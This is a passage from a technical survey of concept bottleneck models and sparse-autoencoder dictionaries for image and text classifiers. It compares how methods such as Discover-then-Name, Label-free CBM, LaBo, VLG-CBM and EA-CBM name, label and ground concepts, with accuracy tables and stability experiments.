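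2. Compare each dictionary vector with CLIP's representations of 20,000 common English words, and name the entry after the closest word. This is possible because CLIP represents images and text in the same space.
3. Train a linear classifier on the entries' strengths, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.

The first two steps do not depend on the task, so the same named dictionary can be used for many classifiers. With this version of CLIP, the bottleneck was 72.9% accurate on ImageNet and 53.5% on Places365, a collection of scene images. An ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features reached 73.3% and 53.4%. On two collections of small images, the bottleneck was 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the linear classifier.

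Accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right, since bottlenecks that use random letters as concepts can also be accurate. Rao and colleagues therefore asked 22 people to rate 15 dictionary entries and 9 of CLIP's original features. For each, participants saw twelve strongly activating images and judged whether the images shared a concept and whether the name fitted it. The dictionary entries scored higher on both questions. But the farther a dictionary vector was from its nearest word, the less coherent its images were, and entries with a poor match often had no recognisable concept.

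A second test used photographs that people had labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues named the entries after these attributes and compared the attributes predicted for each image with the labelled ones. On average, 18.3% of the attributes in either list appeared in both. Predicting each attribute directly with CLIP gave 22.0%, so the dictionary detected known concepts slightly less well than the model it came from.

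Some names were too coarse. Two entries were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those phrases to the word list, each entry got the matching name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a well-known bridge of the corresponding type.

An intervention provides the best evidence that the entries both affect the output and roughly mean what their names suggest. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs in which the landbirds were always on land and the waterbirds always on water. They allowed five concepts per class, and those for waterbirds were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". On test photographs that mixed birds and backgrounds, keeping only the concepts about birds raised accuracy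 from 82.8% to 89.4%, and keeping only the others lowered it to 60.8%. The names were good enough to separate bird concepts from background concepts, although one landbird concept was called "clic" and none of the ten described a part of a bird.

### A bottleneck from the classifier's own concepts

Discover-then-Name needs CLIP because it names entries by distance, which requires a shared space of images and text. De Santis and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to supply names and labels, so their dictionary can come from any image classifier. They first remove entries that are rarely or never active and merge entries whose names mean almost the same thing. This left 278 concepts for the bird data, 73 for ISIC 2018 (skin images in seven classes) and 2,648 for ImageNet.

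For each concept, GPT-4.1 labels a set of images, half of which strongly activate the concept's dictionary entry and half of which do not activate it. Most image-concept pairs are unlabelled, and the training loss skips them. The final bottleneck uses the original classifier's features but learns its concepts from these partial labels, so it does not use the dictionary to make predictions.

To compare bottlenecks fairly, De Santis and colleagues limit how many concepts a prediction uses. A concept's contribution is its value times its weight, without the sign. They count how many concepts are needed to reach 95% of the total contribution, and average this over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 2.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 4.0 and the first three reach 3.8, so the count is 3. With an average count of 5, accuracy was as follows:

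| Model | Birds | Skin images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, no limit | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP version | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The comparison reflects differences in features as well as methods, because Discover-then-Name has to use CLIP's features instead of those of a classifier trained for the task. It still shows that a few general-purpose entries cannot replace concepts from a specialised network.

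De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concept names with random words, such as "bird pizza", and had GPT-4.1 label the images with those instead. The real concepts gave better accuracy when each prediction used about five or fewer, but the random words did about as well when each prediction used ten or more. The system's accuracy is therefore evidence for its concepts only when the explanations are short.

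The quality of the labels is harder to establish. The bottleneck's concept predictions for birds had an AUC of 0.90 on test images, but GPT-4.1 had labelled those images too, so the score measures how well the bottleneck reproduces GPT-4.1's labels. De Santis and colleagues separately asked GPT-4.1 to label 293 of the crowdworkers' bird attributes. It agreed with the workers in 65.9% of cases when given only the attribute's name, and in 69.5% when it also saw example images. Showing it one photograph at a time instead of a grid of 25 raised agreement to 74.0%. The crowdworkers' own mistakes limit how high agreement can go, but these figures are still low. Always answering "no" would have scored higher if the attributes were as rare in the sample as in the whole collection.

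Labelling cost about $0.14 per concept, or some $370 for ImageNet. Presenting the images one at a time would have cost about $9,250.

### Adding concepts where the bottleneck fails

A person can hardly review a bottleneck with thousands of concepts. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, keep only the entries that a task needs. They start with a large dictionary trained on patches of images and an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", that uses the same image features. They then choose entries one at a time:

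1. Fit the strengths of the entries chosen so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares. The part that does not fit is the remainder $R$.
2. Take the images with the largest remainders, and find the patches that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. List the unused entries that are strongly active in those patches.
4. Add the entry with the highest score $\|c_j^\top R\| / \|c_j\|$, where $c_j$ contains the strengths of entry $j$ on all the images. The score is high if the entry tends to be active where the bottleneck is wrong in a consistent way.
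5. Retrain the bottleneck, and repeat until it is close to the teacher's accuracy or stops improving.

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added an entry for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws. The fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls. These are the sizes of the finished bottlenecks and their accuracy relative to the teacher, averaged over three runs:

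| Task | Concepts | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 15 kinds of machine | 110 | +0.3 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |
| News topics (text) | 94 | −0.2 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts (text) | 100 | 0.0 |

The selection rule is partly responsible for these results. On the image tasks, the full method used 145 concepts on average and came within 0.4 points of the teacher, while random selection used 231 and fell 2.1 points short. The final classifier also learns to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so it can stop early on easy images. It was 90% confident about one gorilla image after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% confidence about a polar bear.

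More careful naming is practical when the list is short. Stammer and colleagues use an AI agent that generates or edits images to test its guesses about an entry. Such an agent could test a supposed "hooked beak" entry by straightening the beak in a picture and checking whether the entry's strength falls. They have not verified the resulting names and recommend that a person check them. That is realistic for 34 concepts but a lot of work for 447.

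The method chooses entries that reduce disagreement with the teacher, so it will also pick up the teacher's shortcuts. If the teacher recognises ducks by the water, a water entry is likely to appear in the list, where a reviewer can notice it. The final classifier trains on the true labels, so it may give that entry more or less weight than the teacher did.

### Do two training runs find the same entries?

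A dictionary can also explain an existing network directly. Researchers can test whether an entry affects the network's output by subtracting its contribution from the activations, but subtracting almost any vector changes the output somewhat. If entries are real parts of the network's computation, a second autoencoder started from different random values (another "seed") should find them too.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different dictionary entries when the random seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the entries were shared between seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model uses.

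Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more consistent results across runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary had a vector with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The two papers differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule, so their figures do not contradict each other.

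Removing the unstable entries also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries mostly responded to surface details of text. Their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable entries. Individual unstable entries did not recur across runs, but the space they spanned together did. Two runs can therefore cover the same region of the activation space with different directions, much as the earlier pure and blended concepts for beak and plumage reproduced the same activations.

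However, similar dictionary vectors do not guarantee similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) paired the entries of image autoencoders from different seeds by their dictionary vectors, then removed each entry and its partner in separate runs of the network. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the output was at most half the size of the first effect. In three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second autoencoder had random dictionary vectors.

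In the combination with the lowest share, 208 of 512 closely matched pairs failed. They may have failed because a second run splits one entry into several. Li tested this by replacing the partner with the best weighted combination of all the second run's entries, but few more pairs passed, so splitting explains few of the failures.

In another check, Li kept every dictionary vector of an autoencoder but swapped the encoder weights among the entries, so each vector became active on different image patches. All 640 pairs of original and altered entries failed the test. Discover-then-Name would give both versions the same names because it uses only the dictionary vectors. Its names describe what an entry adds to the reconstruction, so people still have to check when the entry is active.

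More training data makes dictionaries more alike. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, 2% of the entries closely matched an entry of the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's with much less data, so it can't be used to judge whether the entries have settled. More data doesn't remove the instability entirely, since the unstable share in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion activations.

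Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. The original version with a penalty had 81% stable entries and almost no unstable ones on GPT-2, but it explained less of the variation in the activations (83% against 89%). JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each entry, offers a better compromise. At 90% explained variation, 4% of its entries were unstable, compared with 12% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the dictionaries of several runs, kept the entries that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It consisted mostly of stable entries and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

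These remedies address much of the criticism about seeds, but they require training several autoencoders instead of one. They also do not make the entries correspond to human concepts, since every run may learn the same blend of concepts.

### Absorption and random baselines

The parrot in the toy example illustrates absorption. An entry for hooked beaks exists, but it is inactive for parrots because a more specific entry already covers their hooked beaks. The name "hooked beak" fits every image that activates the entry, so inspecting those images doesn't reveal the problem. A user who reads a strength of 0 as "no hooked beak" will be misled. Ghosh and colleagues measured absorption at several amounts of training data and found that more data did not consistently reduce it. Autoencoders trained on less data often did better than the reference.

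Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover known concepts. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as seems to happen in real networks. They tested four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 entries. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

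In real language models, where nobody knows the true directions, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines in which some parts stayed random. For the accuracy of automatic names, the best baseline score was 0.87, against 0.90 for full training. For detecting a given concept with a single entry, it was 0.69 against 0.72, and for editing one fact about a subject without changing others, it was 0.73 against 0.72.

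This is a serious problem for the tests, but it does not show that training achieves nothing. In the baseline that came closest overall, the encoder learned freely and each dictionary vector could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. When the vectors could not move at all, explained variation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict against the method. A new design that clearly beats the random baselines would be better evidence of real concepts.

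### Scoring automatic names

Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure to score names. A language model writes a short description of an entry from up to 15 passages that strongly activate it. A second model then receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the entry, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions.

A high score shows that the description is useful, but the test is lenient because the other 50 passages are random. If an image version used random photographs, "bird" would score well as a name for an entry that responds only to hooked beaks, since most random photographs contain no bird. De Santis and colleagues reduce this problem at the naming stage by including images that resemble the active ones but do not activate the entry.

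A high score also doesn't show that the underlying network has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Many entries still received high-scoring descriptions, because even a random network responds differently to different words. The stability test did reveal the difference, since hardly any of the random network's entries recurred across seeds.

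A stricter score measures how well a description predicts an entry's strength, not just whether the entry is active. On their two text tasks, Stammer and colleagues found correlations between predicted and actual strength of 0.47 for news topics and 0.53 for medical abstracts, so the descriptions accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. The full dictionaries scored lower, at 0.33 and 0.45. Such a name is a reasonable first guess at what an entry encodes, but it leaves most of the entry's behaviour undescribed.

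Names can also be wrong because of how researchers present the examples. De Santis and colleagues highlighted the relevant region of each image for GPT-4.1. Some skin concepts got names about skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 was describing the effect of the highlighting.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction is never perfect, so the activations split into a part that the entries describe and a remainder $r$:

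$$a = \sum_k h_k d_k + r.$$

If an autoencoder explains 89% of the variation, $r$ contains the other 11%. When we use the dictionary to explain an existing network, that network still uses $r$, and no entry accounts for the effect of $r$. A bottleneck built on the entries discards $r$.

As with matrix factorisation, the size of $r$ does not show how much it matters to the output, so De Santis and colleagues ran the rest of the classifier on the reconstructed activations. For birds, the classifier kept 98.4% of its accuracy, but the reconstruction recovered only 89.4% of the gap in loss between having no activations and having the original ones. Predictive coverage looks better by accuracy than by loss because the loss also reflects how confident the predictions are, and a species can remain the top choice while its lead shrinks.

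A bigger problem is that the vocabulary can miss concepts even when it has thousands of entries. Training favours the entries that most reduce the average error. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 whenever it is present. An entry for that concept can reduce the average squared error by at most 0.4 if the concept appears in one image in ten, but by at most 0.0004 if it appears in one in 10,000. The autoencoder therefore tends to use its entries for variations of common concepts first. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the dictionary had room for every direction and still missed the rare ones.

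The training images matter for the same reason. Rao and colleagues found no entries for fine details such as the body parts of birds, and suggested training on much more data with a larger dictionary. Stammer and colleagues adapted the autoencoder to the task before selecting entries. This helped most with skin images, which a general dictionary fitted poorly. Their selection still cannot find a concept that the dictionary lacks, even if the teacher relies on it.

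If the dictionary has no entry for hooked beaks, a user can't add one by typing the words. The closest name might be "parrot" or "hawk", which describes the whole bird rather than its beak. To get the missing entry, the user would have to retrain the autoencoder on images where hooked beaks are common, with no guarantee that one of the new entries will represent them.

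## Concepts written by a language model and scored by CLIP

Adding a concept such as "hooked beak" is much easier when a system builds its concepts from text, because nobody has to label photographs. A language model writes the concepts, and CLIP scores how well each one fits each image. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to build the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, and later systems still follow its method. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reuses two of its prompts with GPT-4. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar procedure to chest X-rays, using GPT-4o and a version of CLIP trained on medical images.

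### From class names to a bottleneck

Label-free CBM, as Oikarinen and colleagues call their system, needs a trained network, its training images and the names of the classes. For a class such as "parrot" it works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising a parrot, the things most commonly seen around one, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt includes two worked examples and runs twice, to reduce random variation.
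2. Remove phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name, near-duplicates, and phrases for which even the best-matching training images get low CLIP scores.
3. Score every training image $x_i$ against every remaining phrase $t_j$. The score is $P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j)$, where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. These scores take the place of labels.
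4. Learn weights $W_c$ that turn the network's own features $f(x)$ into concept values $W_c f(x)$. Training makes the values of each concept rise and fall with its CLIP scores. Drop any concept that still matches its scores poorly on new images.
5. Train a linear layer that predicts the class from the concept values, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

Oikarinen and colleagues measure the match in step 4 by standardising the concept values and the CLIP scores, cubing them and calculating their cosine similarity. Cubing turns 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the images that fit a phrase best count for much more than the rest. Step 4 also allows the method to work with any image network, because it translates CLIP's scores into that network's features.

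GPT-3 produced 177 phrases for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The filters removed 3 that were too long, 10 that resembled class names (such as "a cat"), 10 near-duplicates, 7 with low CLIP scores (such as "passengers") and 5 that the network's features could not reproduce (such as "a wheel"). That left 142 concepts, compared with 211 for the bird model and 4,505 for the ImageNet model.

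The main result of Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) was that bottlenecks trained without hand labels came within 2 to 5 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks on five datasets. On ImageNet, the bottleneck reached 72.0% and the ordinary network 76.1%. Both networks are now old, but the bottleneck's explanations still show how the design helps people find and correct errors. The model mistook a strainer in one picture for a poke bonnet, and its value for the concept "a hat" was high. Setting that value to zero corrected the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues also edited ten weights in the final layer by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on validation images but made 17 correct ones wrong.

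### LaBo and its relatives

LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language in a Bottle*, begins with a much longer list. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about the appearance of each class, and a smaller language model splits them into short phrases. After removing class names, LaBo selects a set $B$ of 50 phrases from the candidates $A$ for each class. It adds phrases one at a time to maximise

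$$\alpha \sum_{c \in B} D(c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{a \in A} \max_{c \in B} \phi(a, c).$$

$D(c)$ is high if the phrase gets high CLIP scores in only a few classes, and $\phi$ is the similarity of two phrases. The first sum favours phrases that help tell classes apart, such as "hooked beak" over "two wings". The second favours a varied selection in which every candidate phrase is similar to at least one selected phrase. If "hooked beak" is already selected, adding "curved bill" increases the second sum only slightly.

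LaBo ranks phrases by their usefulness for the task, while Label-free CBM only rejects unsuitable ones. LaBo also skips the projection and uses CLIP's scores directly as concept values, so the image network has to be CLIP. Only the final weights need training, and the weight between a phrase and a class starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class. This helped when images were scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. With all the training images, the linear classifier was slightly better, at 87.4% against 85.7%.

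An earlier design, the post-hoc concept bottleneck of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), can take its concept vectors from text too. It represents "hooked beak" by the vector that CLIP's text encoder computes for those words. One version adds a residual to recover lost accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that using text this way only works if the network under study is CLIP's own image encoder. The phrases came from ConceptNet, a general-knowledge database that covers specialised classes poorly. When Oikarinen and colleagues built their bird model from ConceptNet, its accuracy was 2.2% instead of 74.3%, because the database had nothing on names such as "groove-billed ani".

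CB-LLM (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to text. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) follows its labelling method. A language model lists concepts that help distinguish the classes, such as "athletic performance" for sports news. A model that represents sentences as vectors then scores how similar each article is to each concept.

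### What a generated list covers

Generating concepts with a language model covers a wide vocabulary at low cost. LaBo's sentences cost about $0.20 per class, or $40 for 200 bird species, whereas adding a single attribute to the bird data by hand means judging every photograph again. The prompt about things commonly seen around a class can also produce concepts that the bird attributes lack, such as the water behind a duck. If a phrase is missing, a user can type it in, compute its CLIP scores and retrain the bottleneck.

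GPT-3 is given only the class names, so its list reflects what people write about parrots, which may differ from what a particular network uses to recognise them. If a classifier identified parrots by a photographer's watermark, nothing in the class names would lead GPT-3 to list watermarks. The filters would not detect the omission, because they check whether the images show a concept and whether the network's features can reproduce the concept's scores, not whether the original classifier relied on it. The final layer's weights are also newly learned, so they describe the bottleneck model rather than the classifier it replaces.

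Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet vocabulary again with the same prompts. The new model was as accurate as the first (71.9%), but the concepts and weights behind its decisions were often quite different, though still relevant. The network's features had not changed, so the difference came from GPT-3's wording and the training that followed.

Some of the phrases are unsuitable as visual concepts. LaBo's three most heavily weighted phrases for the Arctic tern included "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and one for the Barberton daisy was that the flower is named after a city. Another gave the daisy the dandelion's scientific name. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found "loud music" among the concepts of Label-free CBM. GPT-3 can also misinterpret a class name. When asked about the "bishop of Llandaff", a dahlia, it wrote about bishops until Yang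 and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompt.

Other phrases restate the class, so they explain little even if they are accurate. Without the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" in the CIFAR-10 model belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". The similarity filter removes such obvious cases but misses some near-synonyms. In the finished ImageNet model, "a laundry basket" was among the most active concepts for a picture of a hamper.

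Crowdworkers who rated LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts judged about 5% non-visual and 8% nonsensical, and 10% contained words they did not know. Most of the concepts were therefore usable, but CLIP matched them to images poorly. The workers looked at the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for each concept and judged that, on average, the phrase described only 14.1% of them. When Yang and colleagues chose phrases at random instead, the figure was 22.5%. They suggest that their selection method favours specific phrases, which CLIP matches to images less reliably. Some of the images were also too small for people to judge details.

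Label-free CBM did better in a different test. Crowdworkers saw the ten images that most activated each of its ImageNet concepts, and they agreed that the name matched in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for automatically named units of the original network. Filtering out poorly reproduced concepts probably helped, and agreeing with a name is easier than choosing the images it fits. Four of the researchers rated a sample without knowing which model each concept came from, and they were more critical of both models than the crowdworkers were.

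### Random words

Worse concept lists have had little effect on a bottleneck's accuracy, which suggests that the words matter little to its predictions. Label-free CBM's filters removed thousands of poor phrases on ImageNet but made almost no difference to accuracy. When LaBo was trained on all the training images, selecting its phrases at random reduced its average accuracy only from 85.7% to 85.1%. Concepts written by a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters worked as well on ImageNet as those written by the version with 175 billion.

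Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, replaced the concepts with phrases made of one to five random English words and trained classifiers on the CLIP scores for these phrases. On the bird data, 512 random phrases gave the same accuracy as 512 attributes from GPT-3, and 256 did almost as well. With 64, accuracy fell sharply.

They also tried phrases that combined a random colour with the word "wings", such as "red wings". These phrases did worse than random words when the list was long but better when it was short. CLIP gives similar phrases similar vectors, so a long list of them repeats the same information. Vectors for unrelated words are nearly at right angles, so a list with as many of these words as there are image features can preserve all the information in the features.

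A small example shows how a classifier can use meaningless concepts. Suppose an image has two features, $a_1$ for hooked beaks and $a_2$ for green plumage, and the correct parrot score is $3a_1$. Two arbitrary words have the values

$$\text{"fifth"} = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad \text{"handle"} = a_1 - a_2.$$

The final layer can give "fifth" a weight of 1 and "handle" a weight of 2. The plumage then cancels out, leaving a sum of $3a_1$. The explanation "parrot, because of 'fifth' and 'handle'" correctly describes the arithmetic but is useless to a reader.

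Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. Let an image have $d$ features, and let $k$ concepts be random weighted sums of them. For any linear score with weights $w$, the average squared error of the best reconstruction from the concepts is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{if } k < d,$$

and zero if $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With half as many random concepts as features, the bound is already half of what it would be with none.

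In practice, fewer concepts than features can be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a network's activations tend to lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. If that surface is flat and has $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts are enough to reconstruct the activations exactly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they found that bottlenecks with concepts from GPT-3, ConceptNet or the Broden probe set were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random projections.

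These experiments show that when the list of concepts is long, accuracy is not enough to determine whether the concepts from GPT-3 are correct. They do not show that the concepts are wrong. A variable named "hooked beak" may detect hooked beaks even though a random word would have worked equally well in the classifier.

Higher accuracy from CLIP's scores than from hand labels isn't evidence that the scores are better labels. Yan, Wang and colleagues identified 52.6% of birds from CLIP's scores on 312 human-chosen attributes, and 47.4% from crowdworkers' yes-or-no marks. With eight attributes, the figures were 12.6% and 4.0%. CLIP may have recognised some attributes better than the workers did, but its decimal scores can also carry information about the species that the attribute names don't describe.

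### Making the words count

With a shorter list, random words can encode less information about the image. To find a short list, Yan, Wang and colleagues learn a small set of vectors that separates the classes, with a penalty that keeps the vectors close to CLIP's text representations. They then replace each vector with the nearest attribute written by GPT-3. On 200 bird species, this method reached 60.3% accuracy with 32 attributes, while LaBo reached 60.9% with 200. A person can check 32 attributes, but each one must then help to distinguish many species.

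Another option is to test the concept list before training. Tapli and colleagues, whose bottlenecks stayed accurate with random strings, convert each image's CLIP scores into probabilities and calculate their entropy. Four phrases that fit an image equally well have probabilities of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. If one phrase has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. A low average suggests that only a few phrases clearly fit each image, as expected of relevant concepts. This test can expose a bad vocabulary, but it can't detect bad grounding, because a phrase that CLIP confidently matches to the wrong images also lowers the entropy.

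VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, changes both the labels and the evaluation. GPT-3 still writes the phrases, but Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, labels the images. It draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a phrase and gives each box a confidence score. A concept counts as present if at least one box scores above a threshold. Phrases that never get such a box are removed, which is meant to exclude things a picture cannot show, such as "loud music". Training also uses crops around the boxes, so that the concept layer receives the relevant part by itself.

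Srivastava and colleagues introduce the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight in a class's score. They compare models at the same NEC, for example 5, so that no model can gain accuracy by adding up hundreds of small contributions. On five datasets at an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM was between 4.3 and 51.1 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods. Averaged over several NEC values, its lead was between 0.5 and 29.8 points. Much of the earlier methods' accuracy evidently depended on using many concepts per class.

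A limit on NEC also makes explanations easier to read. In one decision by a version of Label-free CBM without the penalty on weights, the ten largest contributions made up almost none of the score, and most of it came from more than 4,500 others. But the limit applies to each class separately, so the five concepts for a class can still come from a pool of thousands.

Another weakness of VLG-CBM's labels is that they contain information about the class as well as the picture. The detector searches each training image only for the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that image's class. If "hooked beak" is on the list for parrots but not for hawks, every hawk is labelled "no" for that concept, even if its beak is hooked. The majority vote had a similar effect on the hand-labelled bird data. This class information may account for some of VLG-CBM's accuracy with five concepts.

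### Random and systematic labelling errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images in which every concept is known to separate good grounding from good classification. Each image contains one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained bottlenecks on labels from different sources, then predicted the class both with the usual learned final layer and with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

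| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Class correct, learned layer | Class correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, as in VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All four bottlenecks look nearly perfect when judged by the learned final layer, but the fixed rule shows that most of their concepts do not mean what their names suggest. With labels from Grounding DINO, the fixed rule did little better than guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Because most concepts are absent from any one image, a model that rarely marks a concept as present can still get 85% of them right. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the failure to the images, which show geometric shapes on a white background and look unlike the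 photographs in the detector's training data. The test is therefore unusually hard for these labelling models, but it shows that a bottleneck with a learned final layer can look nearly perfect even when grounding fails completely.

The first row of the table shows that the kind of error matters as well as the number. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, striped images are labelled "striped" 75% of the time and other images 25% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies can still separate the two groups with a 50% threshold. Random errors did more damage in the bird data, where many attributes are rare. But if a labelling model labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water, the errors are systematic, and the variable named "boat" ends up detecting water.

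Schmalwasser and colleagues express the condition for harmless errors as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\right] = 0,$$

where $\tilde{c}(x)$ is the machine's label, $c^*(x)$ the true one and $f(x)$ the network's features. In words, the errors must be uncorrelated with anything the network detects. They propose the strength of this correlation as a way to rank labelling models, but it is a doubtful guide by itself. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), although Grounding DINO's labels produced the worst result with the fixed rule. Calculating it also requires the true labels that generated annotation is supposed to make unnecessary.

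### Where the evidence for a concept lies

The same problems appear in photographs. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, compared twelve bottleneck models on six datasets where people had labelled concepts and marked the regions that show them. They measured the average precision of the concept predictions. They also adapted Huang and colleagues' location test for birds, so that the box around the most influential point must touch the right region. These are the scores for three of the models and for their own, EA-CBM, with average precision before the slash and location after it, both in percent:

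| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Hand labels, sequential training | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and their parts (PACO-LVIS) | 10.7 / 55.5 | 37.0 / 30.3 | 57.9 / 52.0 | 88.4 / 83.2 |
| Objects and their parts (Pascal-Part) | 41.5 / 57.6 | 81.0 / 56.5 | 84.0 / 55.7 | 90.2 / 89.7 |
| Monuments | 21.3 / 63.8 | 39.9 / 44.7 | 56.9 / 64.5 | 80.8 / 91.0 |
| Artificial birds | 22.9 / 66.5 | 89.0 / 61.8 | 66.6 / 88.2 | 99.3 / 99.4 |
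| Real birds (CUB) | 18.2 / 34.3 | 19.5 / 22.4 | 28.2 / 56.2 | 32.1 / 98.4 |
| Faces | 40.0 / 91.3 | 27.4 / 17.5 | 69.9 / 85.9 | 73.2 / 99.9 |

In VLG-CBM, the detector's labels improved precision over CLIP's on five of the six datasets. Yet VLG-CBM's location score was lower than Label-free CBM's on all six, even though its labels come from boxes around the concepts. This may be partly because a concept the model leaves out counts as a miss. Another possible reason is that VLG-CBM uses the boxes only to label a concept "yes" or "no", so nothing in the training requires the concept value to depend on the pixels inside the box.

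Hand labels gave better precision than CLIP's scores on every dataset, but they clearly improved location only on the two bird datasets. A label saying that a photograph contains a beak does not specify which pixels show the beak.

EA-CBM computes a map of evidence for each concept and uses the map's average as the concept's value. Training rewards evidence inside the region that people marked and penalises evidence outside it. In some images, training also blurs and disrupts the marked region, and rewards the model if this lowers the concept's value more than doing the same to another part of the image. When Yan, Feng and colleagues removed all training on regions, location scores fell by 35 to 81 points, while class accuracy and concept precision hardly changed.

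This remedy again requires some hand labelling. With concept labels and marked regions for only 5% of the training images, EA-CBM located concepts better than all twelve other models on every dataset. The location test is lenient, because the box can touch a marked region even when the most influential point is outside that region, but it is equally lenient for all models.

### Leakage with generated labels

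Moreau and colleagues examined leakage in bottlenecks for text and for images with text. One task was to sort news articles with pictures into sport, music, food and technology. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote 195 concepts. CLIP scored the pictures and a sentence model scored the abstracts. The researchers used the sum of the two scores as the true concept value.

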